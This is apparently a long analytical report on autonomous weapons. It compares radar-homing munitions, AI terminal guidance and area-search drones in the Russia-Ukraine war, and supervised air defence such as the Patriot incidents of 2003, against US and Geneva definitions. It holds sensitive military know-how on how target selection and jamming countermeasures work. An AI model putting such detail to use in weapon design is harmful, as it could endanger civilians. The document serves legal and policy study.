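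### Two weapons that home on radars

Anti-radiation missiles and the Israeli Harpy have nearly the same sensor, and both fly to the source of a radar signal that matches one in their library. If the type of machine determined how a weapon is classified, they would belong in the same category.

In the usual attack with an anti-radiation missile, the aircrew detects a radar that is already transmitting, judges that it belongs to an enemy air-defence battery, and fires. In a 2019 CCW GGE paper, the United States gave a similar example, in which an operator identifies a surface-to-air missile system and fires a missile at it. It argued that autonomy in this case helps to more accurately carry out the operator's intention to hit a specific target. The flight takes a few minutes at most, but the missile can still miss the chosen radar, particularly if the radar's crew switches it off. In April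 1999 an American anti-radiation missile meant for a Yugoslav radar hit a house on the edge of Sofia, in neighbouring Bulgaria.

A Harpy crew launches the weapon from a ground vehicle, often before any radar is transmitting. The crew chooses the area and the signals to look for, and the weapon then circles for hours. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concludes that the last human decision is whether to launch, not which target to hit. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in 2015 that a "man-in-the-loop" takes part whenever the system acquires a target, and denied that current systems had a loitering mode. Yet its promotional material described a weapon that loiters "for many hours", attacking radars autonomously over a wide area. The company may have counted the people who load the library of signals as in the loop, or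 it may have meant a different version. Either way, the promotional material is better evidence of what the company was offering buyers than a general assurance to a researcher.

Invented but plausible figures show how much the extra time and area matter. Suppose an anti-radiation missile can pick up signals from 50 square kilometres for two minutes, while a Harpy searches 1,000 square kilometres for six hours. Multiplying area by time gives the Harpy 3,600 times as much opportunity to meet something unexpected. Suppose also that someone switches on a radar that matches the library but that no commander would want to hit, such as one that also guides civilian aircraft, and that this happens at random about once a day in each 1,000 square kilometres. The chance that it happens within the missile's reach during its flight is about 1 in 14,000. For the Harpy, the chance is about 22 per cent,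 assuming it does not find another target first.

Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, raised this danger at the November conference. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern*, he singled out munitions that automatically find and destroy enemy radars, because they may hit installations that civilians also use.

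The longer search also affects the duty to verify a target. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Sari argues that an attacker cannot finish verification before launch if the weapon selects the target. Sari cites the American law of war manual, which requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target. An aircrew that has located a transmitting radar has a specific object to confirm, while a Harpy crew has only a description of its target.

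Still, there is no clear line between the two weapons. Aircrews can also fire some anti-radiation missiles towards an area where they only expect a radar to come on. Britain's ALARM missile, now retired, could climb, open a parachute and hang there until a radar below started transmitting. In that mode it behaved like a Harpy with a very short search. If a Harpy crew had located one enemy radar and limited the search to its site for ten minutes, the attack would look much like an ordinary missile strike. The useful questions are whether a person selected the particular radar being attacked and how much could have changed since. How much could have changed depends largely on the search time and area, but these do not show whether a person selected the radar.

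### How the three tests class the eight weapons

The table applies the tests from the earlier sections. The machine column follows the usual progression from automatic to automated to autonomous. The American and Geneva columns describe typical uses, and a question mark shows a doubtful entry.

| Weapon | Kind of machine | United States directive | Geneva characterisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Automatic | Not covered | Outside (?) |
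| Encapsulated torpedo mine | Automated | Not covered, as a mine (?) | Inside |
| Sensor-fuzed munition | Automated | Semi-autonomous (?) | Outside if people chose the vehicles (?) |
| Heat-seeking missile, locked on before launch | Automated | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Anti-radiation missile, fired at a chosen radar | Automated | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Harpy | Automated (?) | Autonomous | Inside |
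| Brimstone, laser on one vehicle | Automated | Not covered, or semi-autonomous (?) | Outside |
| Brimstone, radar search of an area | Automated | Autonomous, unless people chose the vehicles | Inside, unless people chose the vehicles |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Automated (?) | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Inside |

The machine column hardly separates the weapons. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, the researcher Heather Roff presented a survey of more than 230 missiles and bombs from the five largest arms exporters, and she had found none that could set its own goals. She thought "detection" might be a better word than "selection" for what most of them do, since they can attack only what matches a stored description. If an autonomous weapon must set its own goals, then nothing in the table is autonomous. But Saxon uses a looser standard, under which an autonomous weapon chooses its behaviour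 to reach a goal that people have set, and the Harpy meets it. The US Navy describes the Phalanx as performing its functions "autonomously". Hayir gives a reason for such disagreements in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*. The functions of existing weapons are not all automated to the same degree, so a single level of autonomy may misclassify them.

The pressure mine is the hardest case for the Geneva wording, which requires a weapon to be capable of identifying a target. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls it an autonomous weapon "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it", quoted in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*. Gisel also counts it as an old form of autonomous weapon. A government could reply that a pressure plate identifies nothing, because it registers weight and cannot tell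 a soldier from a farmer. That is probably the more natural reading of "identifying", but it has the perverse effect of including a mine with a good sensor in the characterisation while excluding the one with the worst sensor. Norway warned of this effect when South Africa proposed adding "positively". The problem matters less for anti-personnel mines, because other treaty rules already deal with them.

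The torpedo mine's status under the American directive is unclear for a different reason. The directive excludes mines, but CNAS (2023) quotes it as expressly covering "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", and the torpedo inside the capsule is one. The Pentagon's most demanding review therefore applies if the torpedo counts separately, but if the capsule counts as a mine, a weapon that may search for targets unattended for weeks escapes that review. The navy's name for the weapon should not decide whether the review applies, since no operator chooses the submarine in either case.

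Whether a sensor-fuzed munition counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what people knew when they fired it. According to the ICRC's 2016 report, some governments and writers class these munitions as semi-autonomous because a person sends them to a specific target area before their sensors switch on. Choosing an area is not enough under the directive, which requires a specific target or group. If an observer has seen four tanks and the shell arrives a minute later, people have chosen a group and the munition is semi-autonomous. If the gunners fire into a wood because tanks might be hiding there, the munition is working as an autonomous weapon and the attack falls inside the Geneva characterisation. The same distinction applies to Brimstone's radar search.

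When a laser guides Brimstone, the doubt about how to classify it has little practical effect, because neither possible category would require senior review. A missile that follows the laser spot all the way might fall under the directive's exclusion for manually guided munitions, while one that uses its own radar for the last stretch is more likely to be semi-autonomous.

The weapons in the table do not become more autonomous as they become more complicated. The pressure plate is the crudest device listed, yet nobody chooses who steps on it. A laser-guided Brimstone has far more computing power, but it strikes a vehicle that somebody has marked. Conn (2025) also uses anti-personnel mines to show that an automated function can be ethically troubling without any AI. Greater sophistication can make a weapon better at recognising targets or give people a better way to point one out, and a definition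 based on the machine alone does not distinguish between the two.

### What long acceptance proves

Some participants at the 2016 meeting objected to the ICRC's broad definition because it would include weapons that states already regard as lawful. The same point also supports an argument for autonomous weapons. Close-in defences have selected and attacked targets without human approval since the 1980s, and by 2016 at least 30 states had them. Torpedo mines and anti-radiation missiles also have long histories. Governments have bought these weapons, lawyers have reviewed many of them, and few people have called for a ban. According to this argument, machines can perform the critical functions without making a weapon unlawful or intolerable, so states have no reason to ban newer weapons merely because they do the same.

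The safety record gives this some support. A speaker at the meeting said that C-RAM had caused no reported civilian harm in 11 years. Another said the same of Trophy, an Israeli system that fires metal balls at incoming rockets and had by then protected tanks in operations for five years. But harm may have gone unreported, and C-RAM operated only for limited periods. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats, and other air-defence systems have shot friendly aircraft down.

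The argument from existing weapons succeeds as an objection to a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets. Anyone who thinks machine selection is always wrong has to condemn the Phalanx, a ship-defence gun, and few people do. The argument is a much weaker defence of new weapons, because states accepted the older ones under particular conditions.

E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) explains that the Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome are relatively uncontroversial because they follow strict parameters they cannot alter, and because shooting down incoming munitions raises few legal or ethical problems. The ICRC's 2016 report found similar limits across existing weapons. Many are purely defensive, attack objects rather than people, work in simple surroundings or operate autonomously only for short periods, and a person supervises some of them throughout.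 Gisel makes the same case for ships' defences, which a crew monitors and which put few civilians at risk.

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. States accepted that a mine could act alone, but objected to it drifting indefinitely while it could still explode.

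Not every older weapon meets all these conditions. The Harpy is an offensive weapon that searches for hours, often without a supervisor, and a torpedo mine may lie unattended for weeks. Defenders of the argument from precedent can fairly say that supervision cannot have been essential. Like the Phalanx, both weapons attack a narrow class of target that is usually military, in places where people expect few civilians. But those places can change. At the 2016 meeting, one participant suggested that autonomy was easier at sea because there was less clutter, and another replied that scientific and industrial vehicles were making this less and less true. A torpedo mine's good record in an empty sea would be weak evidence that it is safe among underwater research vehicles.

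When the target is a person, states have been far more cautious. South Korea and Israel have developed sentry guns whose sensors can detect people near a border or perimeter. Saxon writes that these guns can respond with lethal force, and the ICRC's report notes claims that some could fire by themselves. But participants at the meeting said that a remote operator decided whether to fire the Korean guns and Israel's Sentry Tech. If that is right, their users kept a person in charge of firing even though the guns could find people, which is evidence against the idea that armed forces see nothing special in automating the decision to fire.

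Anti-personnel mines are the strongest evidence against a general tolerance of automated weapons. They were banned even though they had been in use for much longer than the Phalanx has been. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) recounts how countries frustrated by slow UN talks negotiated the ban elsewhere, in the Ottawa Convention of 1997. Most of the world's states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

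A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that states banned these mines because they kill civilians indiscriminately and for decades, not because they work without an operator. On this view, a weapon with a better sensor and a timer would have neither fault. The argument has some merit, but it doesn't fit the treaty's scope well. The treaty bans mines set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, even if they destroy themselves after a few days. It does not ban a similar charge if a watching soldier decides to fire it by hand.

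By contrast, in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, states treated the ability to find a target by machine as a reason to accept a weapon aimed at vehicles, because the alternative was to scatter explosives over everything in the area. The convention bans most shells and bombs that scatter small explosives, but exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions if each one is fairly heavy, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic means of destroying and deactivating itself. Munitions such as BONUS therefore remain legal.

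The positions states took in these treaties can change. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the Ottawa Convention, citing the threat from Russia. Because state practice reflects what governments were willing to accept under the pressures of the time, their departure weakens the claim that states have settled on rejecting weapons triggered by their victims. It equally weakens any claim that long acceptance settles the status of the Phalanx or the Harpy.

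The ICRC's proposals would make much of the older pattern a rule. Its August 2026 working paper recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, not civilian objects that soldiers are using. The Phalanx and a torpedo mine that hunts submarines could probably meet that test. The Harpy could meet it only if its library excluded radars that civilians also use. A loitering munition that searches a town for pickup trucks would fail. The Phalanx's decades of service over open water are not evidence that such a weapon would be safe.

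## Drones that finish an attack by themselves

The Phalanx does much the same job today as in 1980, but attack drones change faster because their makers add functions one at a time, often through software that units download. Most public evidence of this comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot flies using goggles that show the view from its camera. In the basic version the pilot steers all the way to impact, and Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio link to prevent this. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. The link therefore tends to fail just before the drone arrives.

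Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack after it loses contact with its pilot. The pilot places a cursor on a target, such as a vehicle, and approves the attack while the picture is still clear. Software then tracks the target in the video and steers the drone towards it. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes such an attack near the village of Borysivka, where jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones. A Ukrainian pilot flying a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, marked one side of a building and switched the drone to automatic attack. The drone lost contact on the way down but still hit the building.

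As the software improves, the pilot's last decision can come earlier. Underdog, a terminal-guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, at first worked from 400 metres away. By the summer of 2025, its fifth software version worked from 2,000 metres. At about 110 kilometres an hour, close to the top speed of these drones, the flight after approval takes about 13 seconds from 400 metres and just over a minute from 2,000. In a minute, the crew of a targeted vehicle can climb out and surrender, or a bus can pull alongside. The pilot can take back control only if the link to the drone still works.

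### Where an added function crosses the boundary

Engineers can extend this basic lock in several ways. The table shows what each extension leaves to the operator, and how the American directive and the Geneva characterisation would probably class a drone used that way.

| What the software does | What the operator still decides | United States directive | Geneva characterisation |
|---|---|---|---|
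| Steers onto a marked vehicle | The vehicle and the moment of attack | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Finds the marked vehicle again after losing sight of it | The vehicle, as long as the software finds the right one | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Switches to a similar vehicle nearby | An example of what to attack, and roughly where | Autonomous, unless the operator chose the whole group | Inside, unless the attackers chose the whole group |
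| Searches a box on the map for a class of vehicle | The class, the box and the time of launch | Autonomous | Inside |
| Divides vehicles that the operator marked among several drones | The set of vehicles, but not which drone hits which | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Divides vehicles that the drones found among them | The class, the box and the number of drones | Autonomous | Inside |

When a marked lorry passes behind some trees, the drone's software looks for it where it should come out. Engineers call this reacquisition. Whether the software finds the same lorry depends on how long the lorry is hidden and how close a match the software requires. At 40 kilometres an hour, a lorry covers 22 metres in two seconds. If the lorries in its convoy are 50 metres apart, one that reappears within those 22 metres is almost certainly the marked one. After 20 seconds, the marked lorry could be 220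 metres away, with several others closer to the point where it vanished. The pilot has then, in effect, chosen a type of vehicle in an area rather than one particular vehicle.

Under the American directive, a drone that hits the wrong lorry by mistake has caused an unintended engagement and remains semi-autonomous. If its designers meant it to attack the second lorry when the first disappeared, it is autonomous, because no operator selected what it struck, even though the wreckage looks the same. Under the Geneva wording, a drone that switches targets falls outside the characterisation if the pilot had judged every vehicle in the convoy a lawful target, as the officer did with the howitzers in the quarry, but not if the pilot marked only one lorry.

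In an area search, the pilot doesn't mark a target. The drone finds and attacks vehicles by itself, as the Harpy does with radars, so recognition errors matter much more. Suppose the search area contains 20 military lorries and 180 civilian ones, and the software identifies 90 per cent of the military lorries as targets, but also 5 per cent of the civilian ones. The drone may then attack any of 18 military lorries and 9 civilian ones, so a third of its possible targets are civilian. A pilot who had to approve each attack would have a chance to reject those nine.

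Drones can coordinate an attack without crossing the boundary from automation to autonomy. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes a system in which software times each bomber's attack based on its distance from the target, remaining battery power and munitions. If a person chose the target, the software is only scheduling the attack. Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, lets one pilot send dozens of drones to a point where they hover and wait. At a training session described in the same New York Times article, the plan was for pilots to then fly the drones to their targets by hand. CSIS found only small experiments with swarming, and no swarms in which drones communicate, make decisions and adapt together.

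### Hit rates, and who reports them

Interviewees from several military organisations and companies told CSIS that automatic guidance raises the share of successful attacks from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. They agreed on these figures, which are the accounts of users and sellers rather than measurements. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent, in preliminary data from one brigade that used a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee claims direct hits in over 70 per cent of attacks.

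RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reports a test in which the first ten launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit their targets. With only ten launches, the true hit rate could be as low as 74 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and this estimate applies only to attacks under similar conditions.

The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. CSIS reports that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled operators manage 30 to 50 per cent. A drone that succeeds 70 to 80 per cent of the time therefore does so roughly one and a half to two and a half times as often as these experts, rather than four or five times. Technicians who work with such drones told The New York Times that the drones tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This fits the high hit rates better if "accurate" refers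 to the exact point of impact. CSIS found that the software usually guides the drone to a tank, but not necessarily to its weakest part, which a good pilot with a clear picture can aim for.

Independent observations of these drones are scarce. A New York Times reporter watched an Underdog drone chase a car for half an hour, and the driver never managed to escape it. But the car was slow and alone, in daylight, with no trees or power lines in the way. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted by Euromaidan Press called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" and said it works poorly against vehicles on uneven ground.

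None of these figures shows whether the pilot marked a lawful target. For a drone that searches for targets by itself, the most important figure would be the share of attacked objects that were military. Neither manufacturers nor armed forces appear to have published that figure.

The number of these drones in use has grown quickly. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 Underdog modules, though this figure does not measure how many attacks used the automatic mode. Drones under full human control were still far more common then, and they caused most battlefield wounds. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range "middle strike"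 drones. Middle strike drones fly up to about 150 miles behind the front, and Ukraine makes tens of thousands of them a year.

Russia has taken a similar approach. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. If the developers' description is right, the Tyuvik belongs in the first row of the table.

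### Attacks in which no person marked the final target

In an often-cited early case, a United Nations panel of experts reported that Turkish Kargu-2 drones may have autonomously attacked forces loyal to the Libyan warlord Khalifa Haftar in 2020, during their failed siege of Tripoli. Federico Borsari of CEPA notes that the panel offered no evidence that the drones had attacked autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, said that the Kargu-2 uses computer vision to identify and track targets but needs an operator to engage them. An engineer who worked on the drone told Borsari that it is not programmed to attack without human supervision.

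These assurances are not conclusive, because both come from people with ties to the product. They also describe different arrangements, since a supervisor does not have to approve each attack. The panel's report raised the serious possibility that software had chosen human targets in Libya, but it did not establish that this had happened.

Later claims are more direct. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, he also said Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Fedorov was in a position to know, but "autonomous mode" could mean that software selected the soldiers or only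 that it steered the final dive.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, is close to the boundary. Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, software kept them on a planned route and their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. This account is from UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which summarises a Business Insider report from August 2026. If the planners had studied the aircraft parked at each base and chosen them as a group, both tests would count them as targets selected by people. If the drones were to hit any bomber they found there, the attack would be autonomous.

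The best-documented case with civilian deaths raises the same difficulty. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Tom's Hardware summarise a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. These sources said operators had sent the drone towards the station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks had chosen the final aim point. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

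"Fully autonomous" may be too strong a description of this drone. If the operators chose this station as the target and the software only picked a tank within it, the case resembles a missile selecting which part of a ship to hit. The American directive would then probably class the drone as semi-autonomous, and the attack would fall outside the Geneva characterisation. If the operators only sent the drone towards a district with a list of things to attack, it was autonomous under both. Investigators found code listing the classes of object the drone could attack, which shows that it could recognise such objects but not how specific the operators' orders were.

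The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded, killing people sheltering below. It had not mistaken them for a target. Automatic flight can therefore endanger bystanders even when a person has chosen the target, and a test based only on target selection does not cover this danger.

Evidence from Sudan is much less specific. Mother Jones reported in November 2026, citing the United Nations, that drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the country's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of the year. Some of the strikes involved semi-autonomous drones. The figure does not separate those strikes from ones that pilots controlled throughout, so it does not show what automation contributed to the harm.

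### One airframe, several modes

Accounts of the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply lorries, show how hard it is for outsiders to tell which mode a drone is using. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". Trench Art (2026), a military newsletter, likewise describes Hornets that "autonomously hunt" for lorries, which would be area search.

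Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes something closer to terminal guidance. The Hornet communicates with its operator by satellite, and if a steep dive breaks the connection, target lock lets the drone finish the attack. Zhluktenko told Business Insider that all the systems now in the field keep a human in the loop "to a significant extent".

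In July 2026 the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said that the Americans had handed the Hornet's choice of target over to software, which might hit a civilian bus (Feshchuk, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, 2026). By October he was denying that the drone had "smart" AI and said it had only preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition (Lenta.ru, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*, 2026). Neither statement is good evidence, because Kuzyakin was first accusing an enemy and then belittling its technology. Both could still be true, because a preset algorithm can also select a target.

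Zhluktenko's account deserves the most weight because it is specific and comes from someone close to the units. But Brown may also be right about what the Hornet can do. A drone can have both modes, and crews may use one on a road where the link works and the other where it doesn't.

A small change in software can separate a semi-autonomous drone from an autonomous one. The Bumblebee already draws green squares around possible targets, including people and vehicles, often before its pilot notices them. It can also steer itself onto an object once the pilot approves. A drone with both functions needs little more to attack unaided than an update or a setting that removes the need for approval. That change could make the drone autonomous without altering its appearance. Bumblebee units have downloaded software updates remotely, so two drones from the same crate may behave differently if they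 are used a month apart.

An ordinary video of a drone diving onto a lorry doesn't show investigators whether the system had a step for confirming the target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes rare evidence of such a step, in an intercepted video from a drone's own display. The signal drops out several times, a message shows that the system is awaiting confirmation of a target, and a few seconds later the drone locks on.

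The Russian modules in Zaporizhzhia were not encrypted. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software, which makes captured drones harder to read. Ukrainian air-defence officials said the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia had emitted no radio traffic. This suggests that no pilot was sending or receiving pictures, but it cannot show what someone had programmed the drones to do before launch.

Even a readable list of the objects a drone can recognise does not show which of them its crew has allowed it to attack. The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its software to recognise infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. A system may need to recognise a civilian car to avoid it. According to Anews, public information often leaves unclear how much humans were involved in individual attacks.

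### What jamming justifies

The case for terminal guidance on a marked target is strong. A pilot has seen and chosen the target, and without the software a jammed drone may crash with its explosives somewhere the pilot did not intend. CSIS reports that drones with automatic guidance often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. If so, fewer warheads land in the wrong place. The software also compensates for video delays of two or three seconds, which make a moving vehicle hard to hit under manual control.

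Jamming does not strictly require drones to finish an attack by themselves. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal and lets the pilot choose and correct until impact. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who once chaired a Ukrainian committee on AI, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had scaled up this simpler solution and that it had proved far more effective than AI targeting. But a cable is impractical for a drone that flies 100 miles, and area search is most attractive for such drones.

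Jamming becomes a weaker argument for autonomy as the software takes on more of the choice of target. A jammer that reaches 300 metres is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack on a lorry that its pilot marked from 400 metres away, but not to let it attack a different lorry when the first one disappears. Wider jamming, or hills that block the signal, can cut the link before the pilot has seen any target. Commanders then have to either let the software search for one or give up that attack. Searching may bring a large military advantage, but they have to weigh it against the danger to everyone else on the road. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone into a threat to civilians or friendly troops.

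Critics also worry about how the functions accumulate. The Fourth Law's plan, as its founder explained it to CSIS, starts with terminal guidance and adds automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing. Each stage has a sensible purpose, but together they could leave the pilot with only two tasks, launching the drone and choosing a point on the map. Long-range drones have already moved in this direction. CSIS described operators flying the final approach of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, largely by hand. But in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), the Ukrainian defence ministry describes drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach and identify military equipment from live video.

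Ukraine has pursued autonomy deliberately. Fedorov said openly in 2025 that it was trying to stimulate "every stage of autonomy", and a country fighting a larger army has an obvious reason to do so. But a general policy of adding autonomy is not a decision to let software choose which lorry to destroy on a road that civilians use. Software can end up making that choice once two functions are combined, even though officers accepted one to help tired pilots notice targets and the other to beat jammers. In a joint statement with Human Rights Watch (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International called for new law before such systems "become entrenched in military practice".

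An armed force can stop the progression at terminal guidance and brief reacquisition, and forbid software to attack any object that a person has not marked, individually or as part of a known group. For that rule to work, commanders have to specify how long a drone may search for a lost vehicle, how far from the last sighting it may search, how closely an object must match the vehicle, and what the drone does when the time runs out. Otherwise, programmers will set these limits in the next software update.

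## Human supervision with the power to stop an attack

Armed forces can use supervised autonomy, in which an operator watches the weapon and can call off an attack but does not mark each target. The ICRC reported in 2019 that people supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time. Supporters argue that a weapon stays under human control as long as someone can override it. Air defence offers the most evidence on this claim, because crews have worked this way for decades and official inquiries have examined their worst mistakes.

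### What a supervisor needs

A distracted or confused operator who does nothing prevents the attack if the weapon waits for approval, but lets it go ahead if the operator only has a veto.

According to the ICRC, a veto works only if the operator knows what is happening throughout, has enough time to step in, and has a working means of doing so, such as a permanent radio link or a switch. The operator also needs grounds for doubting the machine. Someone who sees only a symbol marking an object as hostile has nothing to check it against. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, argues that operators must understand how a system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, and be able to scrutinise its decisions.

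The means of intervening is probably the easiest of these to build, but the ICRC notes that interrupting an autonomous system is sometimes more dangerous than waiting. If a crew stops its ship's gun and the approaching object is a missile, the missile may hit the ship. Operators therefore have to be right about when to intervene, and when they are unsure, fear for their own lives is a reason to let the weapon fire.

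### How many seconds are left

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship. The missile arrives in 50 seconds at 300 metres a second, and in about 17 seconds at 900 metres a second.

The operator gets only part of that time. Assume the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship, the ship's interceptor averages 600 metres a second, and the radar and computer take 4 seconds to track and classify the missile. The table shows the time left after each step.

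| Time remaining | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Until the missile hits the ship | 50 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Until it is 3 km away | 40 seconds | 13 seconds |
| After allowing 5 seconds for the interceptor's flight | 35 seconds | 8 seconds |
| After allowing 4 seconds for tracking and classification | 31 seconds | 4 seconds |
| After keeping 8 seconds in reserve for a second shot | 23 seconds | None |

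Tripling the missile's speed cuts the operator's time, before subtracting any reserve, to about a seventh, because the interceptor's flight and the computer's work still take as long. Crews can abort some interceptors in flight, which gives them a little more time, but they cannot stop rounds already fired from a gun.

In 31 seconds, a well-prepared operator could read the object's speed, height and heading, see whether it is following an air corridor, query its identification transponder, and perhaps ask a neighbouring unit what it sees. A camera would help. Bode and Watts quote the makers of Crotale, a short-range air-defence system, saying that its infrared camera lets an operator tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. In 4 seconds, the operator can do little more than read the computer's symbol and react, without checking whether the computer is right.

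Short decision times also endanger people when a human gives the order to fire. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1, a Russian-made missile system, shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. By the Iranian account, the crew had about ten seconds to interpret what it saw and could not reach its superiors to ask for permission. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them. In two earlier disasters, one crew had about a minute and the other nearly five, and both still fired at the wrong aircraft.

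### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an operator must authorise each engagement in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

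Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a defender could accept a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace shared with friendly and civilian aircraft. When the army first fielded it in the 1980s, it advised crews against using automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because crews could not respond to ballistic missiles fast enough without it. After the war, the army had great confidence in the system, then cut crew training and assigned less experienced crews.

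On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried its transponder, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

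Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. Programmers had based the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the machine chose the target.

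The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. American investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British summary says that the crew launched the missile but does not specify the mode, while Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were using automatic mode at the time. The crew had time to hold fire in either mode, but it had little reason to think it should.

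After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made the launchers ready. On 2 April, Patriot radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor killed the aircraft's pilot.

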